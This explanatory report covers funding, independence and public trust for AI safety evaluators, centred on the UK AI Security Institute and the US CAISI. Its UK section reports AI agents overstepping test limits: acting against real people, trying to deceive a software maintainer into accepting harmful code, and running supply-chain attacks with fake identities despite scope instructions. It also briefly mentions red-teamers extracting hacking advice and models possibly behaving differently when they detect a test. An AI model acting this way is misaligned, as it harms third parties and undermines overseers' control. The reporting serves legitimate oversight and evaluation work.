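# Government and Philanthropic Funding of AI Safety Infrastructure: Trust, Independence and Company Cooperation

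## Who pays for AI safety infrastructure, and what independence means

AI safety infrastructure is the set of shared institutions and tools used to test AI systems, audit their developers and record incidents. It includes third-party evaluators (organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims), the software and question sets they use, incident reporting systems, research funds and audit bodies. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. Most of this work focuses on frontier developers (the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models).

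The basic unit of the work is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred questions about virology, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a test needs, including computing power, test data, scoring tools and access to the model, either to its answers alone or also to its internal workings. The list also includes the funding and agreements that keep all of these available from one model release to the next.

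Few organisations test whether AI models are safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, puts the number at a few dozen worldwide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, one American and one British. It adds that only a few developers take part, all voluntarily.

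### Why a market supplies too little of it

Suppose a developer pays an outside laboratory to test whether its new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and the laboratory finds that it could. The developer pays the fee and faces a delayed release and bad headlines. The benefit goes to everyone who might have caught the virus, to governments that now know what to watch for, and to rival developers, who can copy the test for free. Economists call this a public goods problem. A seller who cannot charge most of the people who benefit will produce less than those people would want.

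The natural customer for a safety test is the company whose model is being tested, which may benefit from a lenient result and gets to choose the tester. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that evaluators who depend on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. The paper also sets out the case for making companies bear most of the cost, since they stand to gain the most from advanced models. It proposes that public bodies help create a market for evaluations, which would not grow by itself, for instance by accrediting evaluators, providing public tools and brokering deals between evaluators and developers.

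Developers have some reasons of their own to pay for outside testing. Fixing a fault that an outsider catches before release costs less than an accident, and a good report from a respected tester reassures cautious customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" for the expertise and perspective it adds to internal work. But a company acting on those reasons will buy only the tests that are worthwhile for the company, which are fewer than society as a whole would benefit from.

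### Government budgets, philanthropy and companies

Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with the contracts and grants such bodies award. Thurnherr and colleagues credit public institutes with good information security, independence from companies and access to classified material, which matters for some weapons-related tests. They also say that these institutes are expensive and that work done inside government does little to help outside evaluators grow.

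Philanthropy supports METR and other nonprofit evaluators. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is "by far" the biggest funder in the field, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Grants let evaluators try experimental methods and let several groups repeat one another's work. The drawbacks, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, are weaker quality control and less accountability to the public.

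Companies pay in more ways than governments or philanthropies do. They run their own tests, hire outside evaluators and give researchers credits for a limited amount of free model use. Their own testing costs them little because they already have the expertise and the models, but it carries the clearest conflict of interest, meaning a financial, personal or political tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement.

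Evaluators often receive funding from both companies and governments. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR, the European Union's AI Office and a UK government department. Neither "company-funded" nor "government-funded" is an adequate description of Epoch AI on its own.

### Five ways to be dependent

Independence is the ability to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without control by an interested party. People tend to check it by looking at funding, because payments leave records. A hypothetical example shows what this check misses.

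A hypothetical evaluator, Northfield, has fifteen staff, is funded by three-year foundation grants and refuses company money. A developer gives it access to an unreleased model for three weeks. Northfield discovers that the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail after a few rephrased requests, and it publishes the finding. The developer doesn't invite Northfield to test the next model, a decision that breaks no promise and cancels no payment. Northfield can now study only what the public can use, after release, when its results come too late to affect the release decision. Its foundations, which had been paying for pre-release tests, begin to question the value of their grants. Two other evaluators notice and tone down the summaries of their next reports.

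Northfield is financially independent of AI companies by any test, yet a company has punished it and influenced its peers. So it helps to consider each possible dependency separately.

An evaluator is financially dependent when someone with an interest in the result can stop paying. The terms of the funding matter as much as who provides it. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Enron as a warning. The American energy company collapsed in 2001, and its auditor had relied on its fees.

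**Access** is what a developer lets an evaluator see or use, such as unreleased models, internal records and staff. Developers have nearly all the control over it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which OpenAI committed to working with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only if such testing was available and feasible. Even evaluators who are given access may get little time. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release and that it received four, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Testing a model also doesn't show an evaluator how the company operates, and according to *Embedded Assessments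 for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems.

Public bodies can lack access too. Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined a 2025 international exercise on testing AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. The institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They distinguish between contributing to a test and having the means to run and repeat it, and a government can contribute without having those means.

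**Staff and social ties.** Most people who can test a frontier model have worked with or alongside people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer with a background in nuclear power, told NPR that people with the relevant expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed close personal relationships between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Banning such ties would exclude much of the competent workforce, so the realistic remedies are disclosure and rules on who works on which project. It is hard to measure how well these remedies work.

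**Publication rights** determine what an evaluator may publish and what the developer may remove. A developer can fairly remove trade secrets or instructions for misuse, but it can also use the same clause to remove embarrassing findings. Evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what their reports include or leave out. Adan and colleagues point out that dependence on a developer for permission to publish is separate from other kinds of dependence, since an evaluator that can publish freely could lose its computing power next month, and one with ample resources may have a contract that restricts what it can say.

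**Political control.** A government institute is free of a developer's commercial pressure, but it reports to a minister or agency head who may want investment from that developer or a confrontation with it. Officials can replace the institute's director, change the list of risks it studies or cut its budget. The same control that limits its independence also makes it accountable to voters. Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable bodies to play a larger part where the risks are gravest and private incentives work against safety.

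Dependence on developers for access seems the hardest of the five to escape, because neither a donor nor a finance ministry can supply an unreleased model. An evaluator that charges developers a fee could well be more independent than Northfield if the law guarantees it access and the right to publish.

### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report that describes the model and gives results from its evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used these cards to survey the field. It matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then matched that organisation to its funders.

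Developers did 68% of the evaluations (about 353) internally. Outside evaluators did the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. Different developers use the same outside evaluators, and in some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps assess it.

The study also tested whether the evaluators' funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, since in a small field a few funders will end up supporting several evaluators by luck. It was significantly more concentrated, with a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources appearing repeatedly. This could be because donors agree about which evaluators are good, or simply because there are few donors, and sharing a funder doesn't prove that evaluators' findings are biased. But if one or two funders changed their minds, a large part of the field could be affected at once.

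The map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers write the cards, so the map omits any test they never cite, perhaps because the result was secret or unwelcome. On funding, Epoch AI says its list may omit engagements under $30,000, and most organisations publish less than Epoch AI does. If large foundations announce their grants while companies keep small contracts quiet, the map will make philanthropy look more dominant than it is. The 68% also counts tests, so it gives an afternoon's benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert probing.

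*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, also from ICML, provides separate evidence that company reports leave things out. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 third-party sources, and concludes that developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact is sparse and often superficial. The ICML funding map is therefore best read as a record of what developers choose to disclose, and it is the best one available. The small amount of outside testing it shows is hard to attribute to underreporting, since developers have good reason to publicize outside tests that went well.

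### Whom the public trusts to test AI

An evaluator also needs perceived neutrality, meaning that companies, governments and the public believe it favours no side. The clearest evidence on the public comes from a nationally representative survey of US adults, conducted by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, between 25 April and 5 May 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports who respondents thought should test the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts came first with 72%, followed by the government with 48% and each company with 37%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

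The same partners surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026. The headline results in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) cover AI use, training and trust. Trust remained low and had hardly changed. Newer figures on who should do the checking come from other polls, which used somewhat different questions: AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Fathom's *AI Governance*.

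| Survey | Date and respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | April–May 2025, US adults | Who should test AI before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AIPI | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Who should set safety standards and judge compliance | Federal government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
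| Fathom | Spring 2026, American public | Whom they trust to govern AI | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |

Independent experts were the most common choice in both surveys that offered them as an answer. Fathom has an interest in that result because it lobbies for independent verification bodies, but Gallup does not, and its figure is almost the same. Verasight asked separately about compulsory review by independent third parties before deployment, and 89% were in favour.

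Whether government ranks above companies is much less settled. Americans prefer the government for testing and safety standards. AIPI found 59% in favour of government safety testing and 23% against, even after telling respondents that critics fear too much government influence over private firms. On broader questions of trust, companies rank higher, as in Fathom's survey. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a net trust score of −14 on using AI responsibly, and the federal government scored lower. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies. People can want the government to have the power to test AI and still doubt what it tells them afterwards. These results are American, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes much higher trust in government regulation of AI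 in Southeast Asia than in North America or Europe.

The larger gap is that none of these results separates experts paid by a company from experts funded by donations or taxes. Some respondents may have taken "independent" to mean free of company money, and others to mean only that the expert works outside the company.

### Five claims about funding

Arguments about who should pay for safety infrastructure tend to rest on five claims, each plausible enough to need checking against real cases.

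1. Public money lasts longer. A government can write an institute into law and into its budget, and it has a tax base behind it. A foundation can change its priorities at one board meeting, and Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for AI assessment unpredictable and insufficient.

2. Government backing wins access. A state can offer a developer classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that no private tester has. It can also legislate if the developer refuses, so a voluntary request from an official carries more weight than one from a charity.

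3. Closeness to government deters disclosure. A company that describes its own failure to a public body may be handing evidence to whoever will later fine it, sue it or restrict its products. If so, the power that opens the door for government testers also gives companies a reason to say less once the testers are inside.

4. Donations keep findings free of company influence. A donor sells no model and loses nothing when a report is harsh, so the evaluator can anger a developer and still pay its staff. The claim assumes that the donor has no stake in the developers, and that money is the main channel of influence, which Northfield's story gives some reason to doubt.

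5. Audiences believe evaluators without company money more. Readers discount a favourable verdict when the subject of the verdict has paid for it, and suspicion of the industry is already high: in Verasight's survey, 43% said that the rules AI companies propose for themselves mainly serve the companies. Whether people know who funds a given evaluator, or change their minds on learning it, is a separate matter that the polls leave untouched.

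## The UK AI Security Institute: public money and voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute has more money than any other government body that tests AI models, but no law requires companies to give it access to their models. Its record shows how much a government can achieve with funding and expertise alone.

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak first set up a taskforce, which spent its first 11 weeks recruiting professors and an advisory board, according to the institute's website. At a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he turned the taskforce into an official body, the AI Safety Institute.

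TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025, DiscountMags copy) put the institute's public funding at £100 million. By 2026 The New York Times put it at £360 million. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, first from Sunak to Keir Starmer, who led a different party, and then to Andy Burnham. That gives some support to the claim that public money lasts, though three years is a short record.

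### Budget, staff and powers

The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million per financial year. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Other researchers share this national resource, so the £1.5 billion is not part of the institute's budget. The institute also gives grants and leads the Alignment Project, a research fund with outside partners.

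The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could presumably change its leaders or its remit without a new law. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in spring 2026, and Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September.

The institute can't compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It isn't a regulator, so it can't order a developer to fix a fault or postpone a release.

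### From unreleased model to published report

The process begins when a developer promises access. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the AI Security Institute their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The AI Security Institute then reached agreements with individual companies, announcing an expanded research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

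Shortly before a release, the developer gives the institute a version of the model. For hacking tests, the institute can also turn off the developer's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. Testers can then measure what the model can do, which may be much more than the public version allows.

The testers then give the model tasks of increasing difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers. The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model must break into over many steps without human help. One range reproduces a 32-step attack on a company that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A separate red team looks for weak points in the model's safeguards by trying to defeat them. In spring 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice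 out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The institute then tells the company what it found. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and report back.

The institute decides which of its results to publish. It releases some as blog posts and technical reports, and shares many others only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute held back a result to protect the public, a company's trade secrets or a minister's relations with that company.

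It is unclear whether a developer may read the institute's reports before publication, ask for cuts or delay them, because neither the institute nor the companies seem to have published the terms of their agreements. Companies don't tell the institute's researchers how they train and build their leading models. A developer can also withhold a whole model, as Anthropic did in September 2026, and the agreements probably can't prevent that. The similar memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in 2024 were not legally binding, as Jackson explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

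### Whether government backing wins access

Press reports in 2024 described companies as slow to share unreleased models with the AI Security Institute, and the institute had little to show in public that year. It announced in February that it had begun testing models before release, but the first results it published, in May, were for models already available to the public. It may have kept earlier pre-release tests private, so this doesn't prove that companies were withholding access. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release. In November and December, the institute published results of pre-release tests it ran jointly with its American counterpart, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

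By April 2026 the institute was in a much stronger position. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. On the hardest of its narrow hacking tasks, Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6%, compared with 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

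The British institute's advantage seems to have been that public money bought it enough capable testers for a company to learn something from them, along with working links to the intelligence agencies. Government backing alone was not enough, since Australia, Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have similar institutes and none of them received Mythos. Companies don't insist on dealing with a state either, as private evaluators such as SecureBio also test models before release.

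Despite that advantage, the institute got no access to Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. Anthropic released it only to a group of American organisations and, by Bloomberg's account, gave the institute no explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. An American official said this was existing policy for every new frontier model. Yet de Zoete had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review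 of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both accounts can be true only if US agencies tested Astra first or nobody enforced the policy.

The White House reversed course after 17 days. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported this on 11 October, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed it the next day. The interruption was short for an institution but longer than SecureBio's entire pre-release test of Astra. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

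So British government backing helped the institute get access that companies were willing to give, but it lost that access because of pressure from the American government. British ministers could lobby to get it back, which would have been harder for a private evaluator. A British law compelling access might not have solved the problem, since an American company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

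The institute can always test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3. But the institute has measured recent open-weight models as four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If companies withheld their closed models, the institute would learn about new dangers months after the companies did.

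### Findings that developers would not have chosen

The evaluation of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because it supported Anthropic's earlier warning that the model was dangerously good at hacking. Two findings from later in 2026 are better tests.

In July the institute tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The models had internet access, and their developers' classifiers were off. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, found that in 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps on their own) had gone beyond the test and taken 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project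 into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent failures, which weakens the comparison between the models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. The institute also couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

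Anthropic probably didn't welcome the report, but much of it concerns the institute's own mistakes. Staff had left internet access open without reconsidering whether that was still safe with more capable models, and nobody monitored the test as it ran. In some runs, a misconfigured task led the agent to treat the intended solution as impossible, although similar behaviour also appeared in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. The institute published all of this and said it would ask METR for an independent review. METR has received a grant from the institute, so it is less independent than it might appear.

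Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran a safer version of the same kind of test, using other language models to simulate the whole environment so that nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The classifiers were again switched off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the model targeted simulated software projects outside its task, using fake identities to deceive their developers. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Complete attacks still happened occasionally when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

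The test design may have affected these numbers. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A flat "no" might have produced a lower figure for Astra. The older models never asked. The institute said the main limitation was that a model may behave differently after detecting signs that its surroundings are simulated.

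Even with those reservations, the result was awkward for OpenAI, which had described Astra in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office settings. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the institute's result to argue that OpenAI had trained away particular failures without removing their cause.

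OpenAI disclosed the finding. It left independent results of this kind out of its launch announcement but included them in the system card, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The OpenAI *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September and the institute published its account on 28 September, so for 25 days the public had only the developer's version. It is unclear whether the institute chose that order or an agreement required it.

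It is unclear whether either company was punishing the institute. The timing looks suspicious in Anthropic's case, because it withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the report on Mythos 5, which is how the developer treated the hypothetical evaluator Northfield. But the White House request could also explain Anthropic's decision, and it applied to OpenAI as well.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra after its critical findings on Astra. This is better evidence, because at least once the institute published a damaging result about a company and still got access to that company's next model.

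The results of that test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out on 1 December. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building its hardest cyber range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute disclosed a setup error that had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The disclosure weakened the institute's own headline result. This was the second disclosed setup error in about four months, which is a reason for outside checks on the institute's methods as well as its motives.

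### Company veterans, a commercial government and a new name

Many of the institute's senior people came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic.

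The usual reply is that few other people know how to do the work. The institute can also point to the money its staff have given up. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after he joined, and The New York Times reported that the company's value had since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many staff turned down far larger packages from AI companies. These sacrifices address the financial conflict but not the social one. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, and the obvious next employers are the companies whose models they have been testing. Rules on moving to those companies would help more than a share sale does.

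The government also wants other things from AI companies, including investment and services. Burnham told reporters in September 2026 that he was looking for the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI development and keeping it safe (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Two government pilots have used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential security weaknesses. Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives with restoring the institute's access. The politicians negotiating for that access therefore belong to the same government that wants the companies' investment and services.

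There is no public sign that this has softened a finding. The August and September reports both named the company and the model. The private results could be different, and nobody outside can check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help British testing firms grow, for example by setting requirements for government contracts. That could lower the cost of testing, but it would give the institute a stake in the success of an industry it might need to criticise.

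Political pressure could just as easily favour alarming results. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in 2027. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and the next day he told members of parliament that, in the institute's view, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He had also seen the GPT-6.2 Astra results before the public did. These events give readers who distrust Burnham's policy a reason to distrust the institute's evidence too, although they don't show that the institute shaped its findings to suit him, and informing the prime minister is part of a government institute's job.

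In 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, which suggested that it would concentrate on crime and national defence and neglect other harms. The posts listed by the AI Security Institute only partly support this. Many of those from 2026 are about hacking, but since the change the institute has also studied how chatbots inform or misinform voters, how they persuade people, and whether they say they are AI when asked. It has also kept working on alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended. No post title mentions bias or discrimination, but none did before the change either, so the new name probably described an existing emphasis more than it created one.

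### Inspect, software that anyone can use

The institute also makes tools that are useful even to people who don't trust its judgement. The main one is Inspect, a program for running evaluations. The institute released it in April 2024 as open-source software, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. An evaluator writes the tasks, picks a model and decides how to score the answers. Inspect then sends the prompts, lets the model use tools, continues over several turns if the task requires it, and can have another model grade the results.

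The institute has kept adding to Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests, and in August 2025 it released a toolkit for sandboxes, which are environments that isolate an agent from other systems. A later addition, Inspect Scout, helps researchers analyse the transcripts of test runs.

Suppose the institute reports that a model fails a test 30% of the time, and a university group thinks the scoring was unfair. If the test is public and the group can use the model, it can rerun the test, read every transcript and see whether the failure rate changes under a different scoring rule. It can do this without knowing who funds the institute or where its staff used to work.

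Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect. They expect it to lower costs for new firms, which would no longer have to build the same software themselves. British taxpayers pay for the software once, and additional users abroad add almost nothing to the cost.

Inspect doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, and it can't make a secret test repeatable. A flaw in the shared code could affect many evaluators at once, although any of them could find it because the code is open. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Inspect would need sustained government support to become the industry standard. If a future government stopped paying, evaluators could keep using the code already released, but someone else would have to maintain it.

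## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: public money under a change of government

The British institute's American counterpart, which has had three names in three years, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It was set up under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Donald Trump revoked the order after returning to office in January 2025 but kept the institute. Its history is the clearest evidence so far of what an election can change in a publicly funded evaluator.

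### From safety to "super intelligence"

The original institute set out to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and form a research consortium with outside partners, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Members of Congress were already questioning its planned research grants, especially the possible role of the think tank RAND.

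The new government's priorities affected the research partners first. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. In the old version, NIST listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills it expected of members, and encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models. In the new version, it removed those terms, along with work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" and helping the country compete economically. A university group could still test whether a model treats loan applicants differently by race, but NIST was no longer asking for that work.

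In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Yet FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the body's main role was "more or less the same". Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also described its core mission as continuing under a new name, though the advocacy group that published the piece had wanted the institute to survive.

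CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, under an order that Trump signed in late September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and, for now, defines the two terms identically, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

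| | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks, bring partners together | Act as industry's main contact in government, support voluntary standards, test for national security risks |
| Developers with testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, with Google, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026 |
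| Models with a published evaluation of their own | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models, all Chinese |
| Annual appropriation | $10 million | $10 million |

After the election, the center continued to test whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also kept its voluntary agreements and its place inside NIST. Its stated priorities no longer included fairness and discrimination. Its new duties were to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give the center a greater stake in how well American products compare than the original institute had.

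### Flat funding and no law behind it

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years, bringing this year's funding to about $15 million. The core budget therefore stayed the same after the election, though it had to cover more developers and more capable models.

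Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people. Some are very well qualified, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit such people because companies pay so much more, and agreed that CAISI would benefit from more money.

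No statute sets out CAISI's duties, which is why a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its mission by announcement. A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish or neglect, but it would offer less protection from interference in particular decisions, since the administration would probably still choose the director.

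### Tighter White House control in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

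The White House also restricted what CAISI could publish. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop issuing model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

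The halt was less complete than some accounts suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, says that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. The agency's NIST publication list also includes an item on a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, released in August, and guidance on handling incidents that uses the new "Super Intelligence" wording. Reports on American models seem to be missing. That gap predates the halt, since the list has none devoted to an American model after the two joint tests with Britain in 2024.

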